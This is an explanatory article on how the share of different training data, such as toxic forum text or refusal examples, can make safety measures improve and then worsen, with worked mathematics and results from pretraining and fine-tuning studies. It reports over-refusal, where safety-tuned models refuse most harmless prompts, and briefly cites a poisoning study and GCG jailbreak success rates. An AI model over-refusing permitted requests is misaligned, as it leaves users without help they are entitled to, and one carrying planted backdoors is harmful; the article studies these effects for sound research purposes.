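# Non-monotonic effects of data mixture proportions on safety-relevant model properties

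## Mixture proportions, safety measures and the shapes a curve can take

Large language models learn from a mixture of text, such as web pages, code, conversations and examples of requests that a model should refuse. The share of each kind affects how safely the trained model behaves, and a larger share can help up to a point and then do harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed body of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The models wrote more toxic text as 4chan's share rose to 20%. When the researchers applied activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations along a chosen direction while it writes, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share and rose again beyond that.

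That 10% is a turning point, the proportion or amount at which a measured property stops improving and starts to worsen, or the reverse. The same models produced a rising curve without steering and a U-shaped curve with it. A claim about a turning point therefore means little unless the reader knows the stage of training, the property measured and how the researchers varied the data.

### Stages of training and their mixtures

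*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of non-negative weights, one for each kind of data, that sum to one. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that kind. A mixture proportion is one of these weights. It is the share of training tokens (words or fragments of words) or training examples that comes from one kind of data.

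Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data mixture. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a pretraining mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents, 6.9% code, and small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text. These are the proportions used in training, which differ from those in the data the developers collected. The developers had 137 billion tokens of code and drew 409 billion from them, so the model trained on the average code token about three times.

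Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective set of documents. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture contained about 100 billion tokens, of which roughly 27% were web pages, 20% code and 6% instructions with answers.

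Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example prompts paired with desired responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) may follow, which trains on pairs of responses where one is preferred, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering, safety prompts made up about 4.0% of the 2.27 million SFT prompts and about 5.9% of the 200,000 DPO prompts. Safety's share of tokens may be quite different, because one mathematics answer with a long chain of reasoning can be many times as long as a refusal.

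Proportions can also change within a training stage. Chen and colleagues call a mixture static if developers fix it before training and dynamic if they update it during training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and search whose developers raised the share of knowledge data from 10.50% to 14.23% over three midtraining steps and cut repeated pretraining data from 13% to 9%. A single figure for that model's proportion of knowledge data would be an average over the schedule.

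Later training can matter more than the mixture under study. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same dataset, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Comparing two pretraining mixtures by the behaviour of the finished models therefore requires keeping everything after pretraining the same.

### What the safety measures count

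Most measures in this field are rates or scores on a fixed set of test prompts. A higher value is better on some measures and worse on others.

| Property | What evaluators count | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Average score that an automated classifier gives the model's text | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round refusals) that obtain a harmful answer | Lower |
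| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses | Lower |
| False statements | Share of answers that assert something untrue | Lower |
| Abstention | Share of questions the model declines to answer | Higher where it lacks the answer, lower where it has it |
| Group disparity | Gap between groups of people in error rate or treatment | Lower |
| Robustness | Accuracy that remains under attack, or on data unlike the training data | Higher |

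Several of these safety measures are easy to improve in a useless way. A model that refuses everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, came close to producing such a model when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general harmfulness benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. They concluded that researchers should report the two rates together.

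Honesty measures have the same weakness, because a model that always abstains never says anything false. A disparity between groups can also shrink because results for the better-served group got worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model's average loss can stay stable while its performance on rare cases degrades, and that losing rare data may harm marginalised groups most. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that changing the mixture did no harm.

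### Three ways to vary the same data

Suppose a developer has 10,000 general training examples and 2,000 refusal examples. Adding all the refusals gives 12,000 examples, 16.7% of them refusals. Replacing 2,000 general examples with the refusals keeps the total at 10,000 and makes the refusal share 20%. If the developer had 98,000 general examples instead, adding the refusals would make their share 2%. The three resulting models may behave quite differently, even though the refusal data are identical.

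An addition sweep is a set of training runs that adds growing amounts of one kind of data to a fixed amount of the rest. Li and colleagues chose this design so that no bad effect could come from a loss of clean text. But total training data also grew, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more forum text trained for longer. If the horizontal axis shows the added data's share of the mixture, equal steps along it also represent larger and larger additions. With 100 units of other data, a 10% share takes 11 units of the added kind, 20% takes 25, and 50% takes 100.

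An experiment can also lower one kind of data's share of the mixture by adding other data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on difficult harmful prompts alone with training on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless ones. With the harmless prompts added, attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest prompts. Across the 8-billion-parameter variants, refusals of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. Since the harmful examples were unchanged, the harmless ones must account for the whole change, whether through their content or through the extra training they added.

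A replacement sweep holds the size of the training run fixed, so adding one kind of data displaces another. Developers often test new sources this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small test runs that each drew half their data from the standing mixture and half from the new source. If a safety measure worsens in a replacement sweep, the cause could be too much of the new data or too little of the data it displaced, and the curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

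Repetition adds a complication when data are scarce. If a run of T tokens takes a share h from a source of n tokens, the model sees that source T × h / n times. WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, has about 117 million tokens. If it made up half of the training data, the model would see it about four times in a one-billion-token run and about 43 times in a ten-billion-token run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of such high-quality text at several training lengths and found a U-shaped curve in validation loss, the error on unseen text, at each one. The best share fell as the runs grew longer. Validation loss is not a safety measure, but the same arithmetic applies to a small set of refusals or documents about AI behaviour.

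In research on models trained on other models' output, the study design can greatly change the result. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that test error in linear models grows with every round if new synthetic data replace the old data, but stays below a fixed bound if the new data are added to the old. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many prominent predictions of model collapse unrealistically assume that all earlier data are deleted.

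Researchers can also vary the number of documents of a given kind rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models of every size they trained, although the documents' share of the data differed about twenty-fold. A turning point will carry over to a larger dataset only if it is stated in terms of whatever drives the effect, whether that is the number of documents or the balance between kinds of data.

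### Four shapes

In the simplest curve, a measure keeps rising or keeps falling over the whole range tested. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that the general usefulness of two 7-billion-parameter models gradually declined as the share of safety examples in SFT grew. Such a curve may still reverse direction just past the last point tested.

Saturation is a change that levels off. In the same experiments, refusal of harmful requests improved with the safety share but showed no meaningful gain at very high shares. Every rate must level off eventually, since none can go below 0% or above 100%. When one measure levels off, the extra data may still be changing the model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone and found that refusal of harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps, while refusal of harmless ones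 kept climbing and passed 80% in three of the models by step 10. These results track training time, not mixture proportion, but a plateau in a sweep over shares can also hide continued change in another measure.

A true turn is a reversal in a single measure considered on its own. The steered toxicity curve at the start of this section has that shape, as does over-refusal in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its over-refusal rate fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share of general data rose from 10% to 50%, then increased to 11.8% at 60%. With 34 test prompts per point, that increase amounts to two extra refusals, and the researchers wrote that they could not tell a real effect from noise with their sample.

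The fourth shape is a curve with a best point that exists only because someone combined two monotonic curves. As an invented example, let p be the share of refusal data in a fine-tuning set. Suppose that harmful compliance, the rate at which the model obeys harmful requests, is 0.4 exp(−20p), and that over-refusal is 0.5p. More refusal data always lowers harmful compliance and raises over-refusal, but the sum of the two has a minimum. The slope of the sum is −8 exp(−20p) + 0.5, which equals zero when exp(−20p) = 1/16, so the sum is lowest at p = ln(16)/20, or about 13.9%.

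| Share of refusal data | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Equal-weight sum | Sum with over-refusal tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 5% | 0.147 | 0.025 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| 8.4% | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.117 | 0.201 |
| 13.9% | 0.025 | 0.069 | 0.094 | 0.233 |
| 20% | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.307 |
| 30% | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.451 |

Both sums are U-shaped, although each measure alone is monotonic. If over-refusal counts three times as much, the best share of refusal data falls to ln(16/3)/20, about 8.4%. For a general weight w on over-refusal, it is ln(16/w)/20, and for w of 16 or more the best share is zero. A developer who wanted to minimise harmful compliance while keeping over-refusal at or below 5% would choose a 10% share. The data are the same in each case, but the best share depends on how bad one judges refusing a harmless request to be,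 compared with answering a harmful one.

A published optimum can depend on how different measures are weighted. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 15 combinations of safety examples and examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and chose 1,200 of each because that balanced two error rates. It supported the choice with a Pareto analysis, which looks for combinations that no other combination beats on both measures at once. Such an analysis can rule out bad mixtures, but it usually leaves several good ones, and choosing among them requires deciding how much weight to give each error rate.

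In the results of López-Ávila and colleagues, the better model depends on how unsafe responses are weighted against refusals of harmless requests. With equal weights, the untrained model has a combined score of 28.3 against 74.1 for the trained model (lower is better). The trained model scores better only if an unsafe response counts more than about 2.8 times as much as a refusal of a harmless request. That figure assumes that users send harmful requests as often as harmless requests that look dangerous, which is unlikely for most services.

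## Mathematical models in which extra data first helps and then hurts

Combining two monotonic measures can produce a best mixture, but a single measure can also reverse direction. In the simplest mathematical explanation, a developer has only a few examples of the target task and plenty from a slightly different source. The extra examples make the model's estimates less noisy but also pull them towards the wrong answer, so adding a few can help even when adding many would do harm.

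### A classifier with a single threshold

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) proves that extra data from outside the target distribution can first help and then hurt Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. Each example is one number. The two classes in the target data have averages −μ and +μ and the same standard deviation, σ. The outside data have the same two classes, but both averages are higher by Δ. The method puts a threshold halfway between the two class averages in its training data and assigns every number above it to the upper class. The training data don't indicate which examples came from outside.

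The best threshold for the target is zero. With n target examples and m outside examples, the threshold lands on average at mΔ/(n+m), with a variance of σ²/(n+m). Outside data therefore steady the threshold while moving it away from zero. The expected error rate on the target is

½ [Φ((b − μ)/√(1 + v)) + Φ((−b − μ)/√(1 + v))]

where b = mΔ/(n+m), v = 1/(n+m), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula assumes that σ is 1. For any other σ, one must first divide μ and Δ by it, as the paper's appendix explains. The paper's main example has n = 100, μ = 5 and σ = 10. Without the division, the formula would give an error rate below one in a million when there are no outside data. The correct figure is 30.94%.

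With Δ = 1.6, the error rate falls to 30.93% near m = 24 and then rises towards 31.08% as outside data outweigh the target data. (The paper's caption puts the minimum at m = 28, where the error rate is almost identical.) Even a perfectly placed threshold would have an error rate of 30.85%. The turning point is mathematically certain in this example, but the gain is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, far too small for an ordinary evaluation to detect.

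De Silva and colleagues used the example to prove that, for some pairs of target and outside distributions, a little outside data lowers the target error and a lot raises it above its level with no outside data. The theorem rules out any general rule that outside data always help or always hurt, but it does not show how often the reversal occurs. An established upper bound on error when training and target data differ did not predict the reversal. In the main example, the bound was too loose to be informative and did not fall and then rise with the true error.

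### Where the turning point comes from

The threshold behaves like an estimate of an average, so a simpler calculation shows the mechanism. Take n target samples with variance s² and m outside samples with the same variance but an average that differs by d. If the learner pools them all, its mean squared error is

(md/(n+m))² + s²/(n+m).

Outside data increase the first term, the squared bias, and reduce the second, the variance. The table uses n = 100, s = 10 and d = 1.6, as in the example above.

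| Outside samples (m) | Share of all data | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 19.4% | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 39.0% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 66.7% | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 2.12 | 0.09 | 2.21 |
| No limit | towards 100% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 2.56 |

If p is the outside share of the data, m/(n+m), the error is d²p² + (s²/n)(1 − p), which is quadratic in p. The error is lowest at p = s²/(2nd²), which is 19.5% here, and returns to its starting value at twice that share. The minimum is below 100% only if 2nd² is greater than s². If the shift is too small to meet that condition, any amount of outside data helps. If nd² is between s²/2 and s², the error falls and then rises, but never exceeds its value with no outside data.

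The best share depends on how much target data there is. With 1,000 target samples instead of 100, the best number of outside samples is about 20, or 2.0% of the data. With 10,000 it is still about 20, or 0.2%. As n grows, the best m approaches s²/(2d²) and the best share shrinks towards zero. The depth of the dip is s⁴/(4n²d²), so ten times as much target data makes it a hundred times shallower. If this mechanism were responsible, a share that worked in a small experiment would be much too high in a large one.

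The shape of the error curve also depends on the study design. The table describes an addition sweep, which produces a U-shaped curve. In a replacement sweep of the same two sources, the total, n + m, stays fixed, so the variance stays fixed too and only the bias changes. The error therefore rises steadily from the first sample replaced.

### Mismatched answers and mismatched inputs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already derived such a curve for linear regression in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, though De Silva and colleagues knew of no earlier prediction of one. They combined a target and a source dataset that had different true coefficients. With k input features, n target examples and noise variance s², the error from target data alone is s²k/(n−k). Source data help in any amount if the expected squared distance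 between the two sets of coefficients is no greater than that error, and hurt in any amount if it is at least s²n/(n−k). Between those limits, source data help only up to a certain amount.

In the simpler estimate above, by contrast, the first outside sample helps whenever the shift d is no greater than the standard deviation s, because bias grows with the square of the outside share and so is small at first. In regression, the gap between the source's answer and the target's varies from input to input and acts like extra noise from the first example. A curve that worsens from the start therefore fits the same broad account if the sources differ enough.

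Yang and colleagues also tried a practical version with neural text classifiers. They added source data in steps and stopped when performance dropped. Across 15 case studies, this cut computation by 65% without reducing accuracy.

Two sources can also differ in their inputs while agreeing on the right answers. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, again in regression. Since the extra data introduce no wrong answers, an ideal learner never does worse with more of them. A mixture can even reduce error faster than either source alone if the extra source covers what is rare in the target data and its size grows at a suitable rate relative to the target data. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in an 81.5-million-parameter language model whose target was text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Mixing made error fall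 faster when the amount of other text grew as the 1.25th power of the amount of target text, but not noticeably at powers of 0.75 or 1.75. The agreement with theory is only qualitative, because the regression model puts the useful range below a power of 1.

Conflicting labels need not produce a reversal either. In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), a regression model is trained on some data labelled for performance and some labelled for safety. Its performance error falls more and more slowly as the dataset grows, which is closer to saturation than to a reversal.

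### Image experiments and the remedy of weighting

De Silva and colleagues looked for the reversal in neural networks that classify images. In one experiment, the target data were 100 pictures of birds and cats from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the outside data were rotated pictures of the same two animals. As outside pictures were added, error fell steadily for small rotations but fell and then rose for larger ones. At 60 and 135 degrees, error was higher with 20 outside pictures per target picture than with fewer. Adding blurred pictures of frogs and horses steadily reduced error when the blur was slight and produced a reversal when it was heavy. They also found reversals when adding sketches to photographs and when adding rotated handwritten digits to upright ones.

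Other cases stayed monotonic. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the outside pictures came from the larger photograph collection ImageNet, adding outside pictures kept reducing the error, though more slowly than adding target pictures did. The reversal also weakened or disappeared as the number of target pictures grew, as expected from the calculation above. The image results support the bias-variance account fairly well, but only for small classifiers with very little target data.

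Pretraining lowered the network's overall error, but the error still rose as the share of outside data grew. The network was pretrained on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then fine-tuned on target pictures mixed with ships and trucks. Data augmentation (training on cropped and flipped copies) and careful tuning of the training settings did not prevent this rise either.

Weighting did help. If the outside examples can be identified, the learner can minimise α times the average target loss plus (1 − α) times the average outside loss. With a well-chosen α, the target error in the discriminant example fell steadily as outside data increased. In the image experiments, the best α was often close to 1 but never equal to it, so giving even very different images a little weight reduced the target error.

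The simple estimate shows why this works. If the outside average gets weight w and the target average gets 1 − w, the error is w²(d² + s²/m) + (1 − w)²s²/n. More outside samples shrink only the s²/m term, so the lowest achievable error can only fall. With the numbers in the table, it falls from 1.00 to 0.87 at m = 24, 0.80 at m = 64 and 0.72 with unlimited outside data. Having more outside data available therefore does no harm if it is weighted well, but the developer still has to choose the weight, and the best value is 28% in the unlimited case.

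De Silva and colleagues call their remedy a proof of concept because it requires knowing which samples come from outside the target distribution and having separate target data for choosing α. Language-model developers usually know where each document came from, and they already set sampling weights by source. The second requirement is more likely to be difficult for them, because the target for a safety property is how people will use the model, and a fixed set of test prompts may represent that poorly.

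### Competition for limited capacity

Other models assume that data are plentiful and the network is too small to learn all of them. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and tested how many of the biographical facts a model could recall. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none while biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped, and at a 20% share the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

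Their explanation assumes an ideal learner that allocates its limited capacity to reduce total loss as much as possible. Let r be the biographies' share of the data and q the frequency of each fact within them. Suppose the loss on web text is A/M^α plus a constant, where M is the capacity allocated to web text. One more unit of capacity then reduces total loss by rq if it goes to biographies, and by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1) if it goes to web text. The gain from web text shrinks as the model grows, and the learner allocates no capacity to biographies until that gain falls to rq. Since all the facts are equally frequent, they become worth learning at the same model size, which produces the jump.

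For small shares, the threshold frequency is roughly proportional to 1/(qM^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from web-text loss, so doubling a model's size should divide the threshold frequency by about 2.4. Their measurements on biographies gave a factor of about 2.2, which is close for such a simple theory.

Recall only rises as the biographies' share of tokens grows, so the threshold is not a turning point. But recall rose and then fell when the researchers increased the number of different biographies and kept their share of tokens fixed. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy was 23.53% with 320,000 biographies, 37.46% with 640,000 and 39.81% with 720,000, but nearly zero with 800,000. Each extra biography reduced how often the model saw the others, until all of them were below the threshold. A developer who made a small safety dataset more varied without giving it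 more tokens could run into the same problem, at least for content that the model must memorise item by item.

Most safety training is less like memorizing people's birthdays, which are unrelated to each other. Refusing one request for a weapon recipe has much in common with refusing another, so the examples reinforce each other. The theory assumes that the two sources contain no overlapping information. Gu and colleagues also expect the jump to be less distinct in real collections, where some facts are easier or more common than others.

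In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) allow for some overlap. In their model, all domains (code or mathematics, for example) share a core of common skills, and each has its own rare skills, whose frequency falls off as a power law. Only the rare skills compete for capacity. This model produces a gradual trade-off. As a simplified case, suppose that two domains each have a loss of 1/x when they receive x units of capacity. An ideal learner then divides capacity in proportion to the square roots of their shares of the data, so a domain with 10% of the data gets 25% of the capacity. Even a domain with a very small share gets some capacity, because its most common skills are always worth learning.

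Dai and Zheng used artificial data to test the assumption that rare skills do not overlap, and found that their fitted model stayed accurate when up to 40% of those skills overlapped. Their theory is also the basis for a method of fitting mixing laws, which the later section on prediction covers. In both capacity models, more data from one domain improves that domain at the others' expense, so the best mixture minimizes a sum of monotonic losses. If a single safety measure depended on two domains, it could still improve and then worsen as one domain's share grew. For example, spotting a disguised harmful request takes both general comprehension and refusal training.

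### Learning curves that worsen with more of the same data

More data from the target distribution do not always reduce error. De Silva and colleagues assume that they do, which is true for the simple average used above, but *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects many cases where it is false. These cases concern expected error, averaged over many possible training sets, so unlucky samples do not explain them.

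In "peaking", error rises to a maximum and then falls again. For some linear classifiers, the peak comes when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of input features, where the fitted model is least stable. Researchers call the same pattern in deep networks double descent. In "dipping", error improves at first, then worsens and never recovers, even with unlimited data. Dipping requires that the model cannot represent the best solution and that training optimises something other than the evaluation measure. Loog and Viering interpret harm from outside data as a kind of dipping, because the learner optimises performance on the combined data while the evaluation covers only the target.

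Loss can also rise temporarily when a learner starts from a good prediction. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, so it predicts heads with probability one half. If the coin is fair, that prediction is already perfect. After one flip, the learner's probability of heads moves to one third or two thirds, and its expected loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.085 bits. With enough flips, the loss falls back toward 1 bit. A language model that already behaves well could similarly get worse after its first few fine-tuning examples, even if the examples are sound.

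These shapes occur on real data, but in a minority of cases. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested about two dozen standard learning methods on 72 curated tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves either worsened significantly at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Dipping appeared in 7.1% and peaking in 4.4%, though the peaking figure is weak evidence because the test could produce up to 5% false positives. The overall share varied widely by method, from 1.5% for decision trees to 27.9% for simple neural networks and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Rescaling the inputs largely fixed the neural networks' curves. These results don't give a rate for language models, but they suggest that a reversal can depend on the training method as much as on the data.

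### Whether the assumptions hold after post-training

The bias-variance account requires target data to be scarce, which it rarely is in pretraining. For the best outside share to be 10%, the shift d must be about 2.2 times the standard error of the estimate from target data alone. With 20 billion tokens of clean text, as in the 4chan experiments of Li and colleagues, that standard error would be tiny unless very little of the text was relevant to toxicity. For d to be that small, the two sources would have to be almost identical in the relevant respect, and 4chan and clean web text are not. The account is more plausible for fine-tuning, where a developer may have only a few hundred or a few thousand safety examples.

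It also assumes a single shift between sources, but a source can be close to the target on one property and far from it on another. For example, abusive forum text may help a model recognise abuse but also make it more likely to write abusive text. Each of these two behaviours would then have its own turning point, or none.

Loog and Viering's conditions for dipping are easier to satisfy. Pretraining and SFT train a model to predict text, while evaluators measure attack success or over-refusal, so training and evaluation are nearly always mismatched. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and they can't be used to predict where a reversal would occur. Limited capacity is more likely to be a problem for small models and rarely seen facts than for broad habits such as refusal.

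Later training can also hide a turning point. Suppose the final estimate after post-training gives weight 1 − λ to what the model learned earlier and λ to new, unbiased evidence about the same target. If the errors in the two are independent, the earlier mean squared error is multiplied by (1 − λ)² in the final estimate. The turning point stays at the same share, but when λ is one half, the dip in the table shrinks from about 0.10 to about 0.02.

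This kind of averaging cannot explain the U-shaped curve that Li and colleagues found after steering. If steering had removed the same amount of toxicity from every model, the curve would have kept rising, as it did without steering. Steering must have worked better on models that had seen some forum text, which Li and colleagues attribute to toxicity being less entangled with other features inside those models.

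## Pretraining experiments that vary harmful text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed toxic documents from web text at several levels of strictness and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. This finding prompted Li and colleagues to run their 4chan experiment, which asked whether a model that recognises toxicity well might be easier to detoxify after pretraining.

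### What filtering costs

Longpre and colleagues scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and removed those above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on the test tasks. The table gives results for C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0% |
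| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which could explain part of the decline. But a smaller dataset can't easily explain the last row, where performance rose even though the researchers removed the least toxic 8% of the data. That inverse filter also gave the best toxicity recognition on every dataset they tested.

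Toxic text also tends to come from useful sources. When Longpre and colleagues removed books, which made up about 7% of a second collection called the Pile, toxic generation fell by about 6%, but toxicity recognition fell by about 1%. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic generation by about 4%. These results show a trade-off between separate measures.

### 4chan at six proportions

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on C4 plus 4chan posts. They tested 4chan shares from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each share. They considered 25% too high for practical use but included it to ensure the sweep went past any best point.

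The forum text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so all three models did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers steered the models using probes, which are simple linear classifiers used to detect toxic text from a model's internal activations. They trained a probe for each attention head (a component that passes information between positions in the text), chose the top 30 heads, and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity during generation. They tested three steering strengths.

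Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks: ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the output, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, because steering can damage a model's general language ability.

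| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

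The fairest comparison is between models with similar loss. With weak steering, the 10% model has a ToxiGen score of 16.25 at a loss of 2.65. Even with medium steering, the clean model scores 28.31 at a loss of 2.72, so the 10% model is better on both measures. The 10% model is still better under heavier steering, scoring 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, compared with 19.82 at 2.88 for the clean model.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is much smaller. Linear interpolation between the clean model's results gives a toxicity of about 24 at a loss of 2.65 and about 15 at 2.85. The 10% model scores 20.09 and 14.28 at those losses, so it is about four points less toxic with weak steering and only slightly less toxic with medium steering. This may be because the researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen text, which could have made the steering better suited to that benchmark.

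Above a 10% share, steered toxicity rose again at every strength, although it stayed below the clean model's level.

### The same models after SFT and DPO

Deployed models rarely use steering, so results after ordinary post-training matter more in practice. Li and colleagues applied SFT with general instruction data and DPO with general preference data to models pretrained with five of the shares of harmful text.

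| 4chan share | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The strongest evidence that some toxic pretraining text can help comes from the DPO results. DPO barely changed the clean model's ToxiGen score of 41.40, but it lowered the 10% model's score from 49.50 to 27.45. It also lowered the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 13.02. Loss varied only between 2.70 and 2.75 across the DPO models, so these drops are unlikely to be due to worse language ability.

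All four columns fall and then rise, but the rises are more convincing after DPO than after SFT. For a score between 0 and 100 with an average near 29, the choice of 3,000 prompts contributes a standard error of at most about 0.8. The late rises of 2.5 and 3.0 points after DPO are larger than such errors would usually produce, while those of 0.8 and 0.6 points after SFT are not. Results also vary between training runs, and two runs per share give only a rough idea of how much.

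The location of the turning point is also uncertain. After both SFT and DPO, the lowest score is at 15% on ToxiGen and at 10% on RealToxicityPrompts, and the scores at 10% and 15% are nearly the same. A minimum anywhere between 5% and 20% would be consistent with the DPO results. A later section fits a curve to those results.

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining text protects against jailbreaks. They used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. On 200 requests, the attack success rate without steering was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model.

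The steered rates correspond to 92 and 77 successful attacks. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is only about 1.5 times its standard error of about 4.9 points. Strong steering also raised the 10% model's loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, and a model that writes less coherently may give fewer usable harmful answers. The test covered only two shares, so it couldn't have revealed a turning point.

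No published study appears to have repeated the sweep with a larger model. Li and colleagues describe 10% as the best share for their small models and datasets, and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

The proposed mechanism starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than internal dimensions must represent some of them along overlapping directions. Let v_i be a vector of length one that points in the direction for concept i. Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as

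E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i.

This is the largest absolute cosine similarity between the concept's direction and any other. It is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

Suppose a network represents three concepts in two dimensions. If their directions are evenly spread, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If one concept is at right angles to the other two, its entanglement falls to 0, but the other two must share a line, so their entanglement rises to 1. Giving one concept a clean direction can therefore increase the entanglement of the others.

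Entanglement matters for steering because shifting the model along one direction also shifts it along every overlapping direction. If toxicity and a harmless concept have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a shift against toxicity also shifts the model against the harmless concept by 80% as much, compared with 20% at a similarity of 0.2. If toxic text is rare, mistakes about it add little to the training loss, so training does little to make the model represent toxicity in its own direction.

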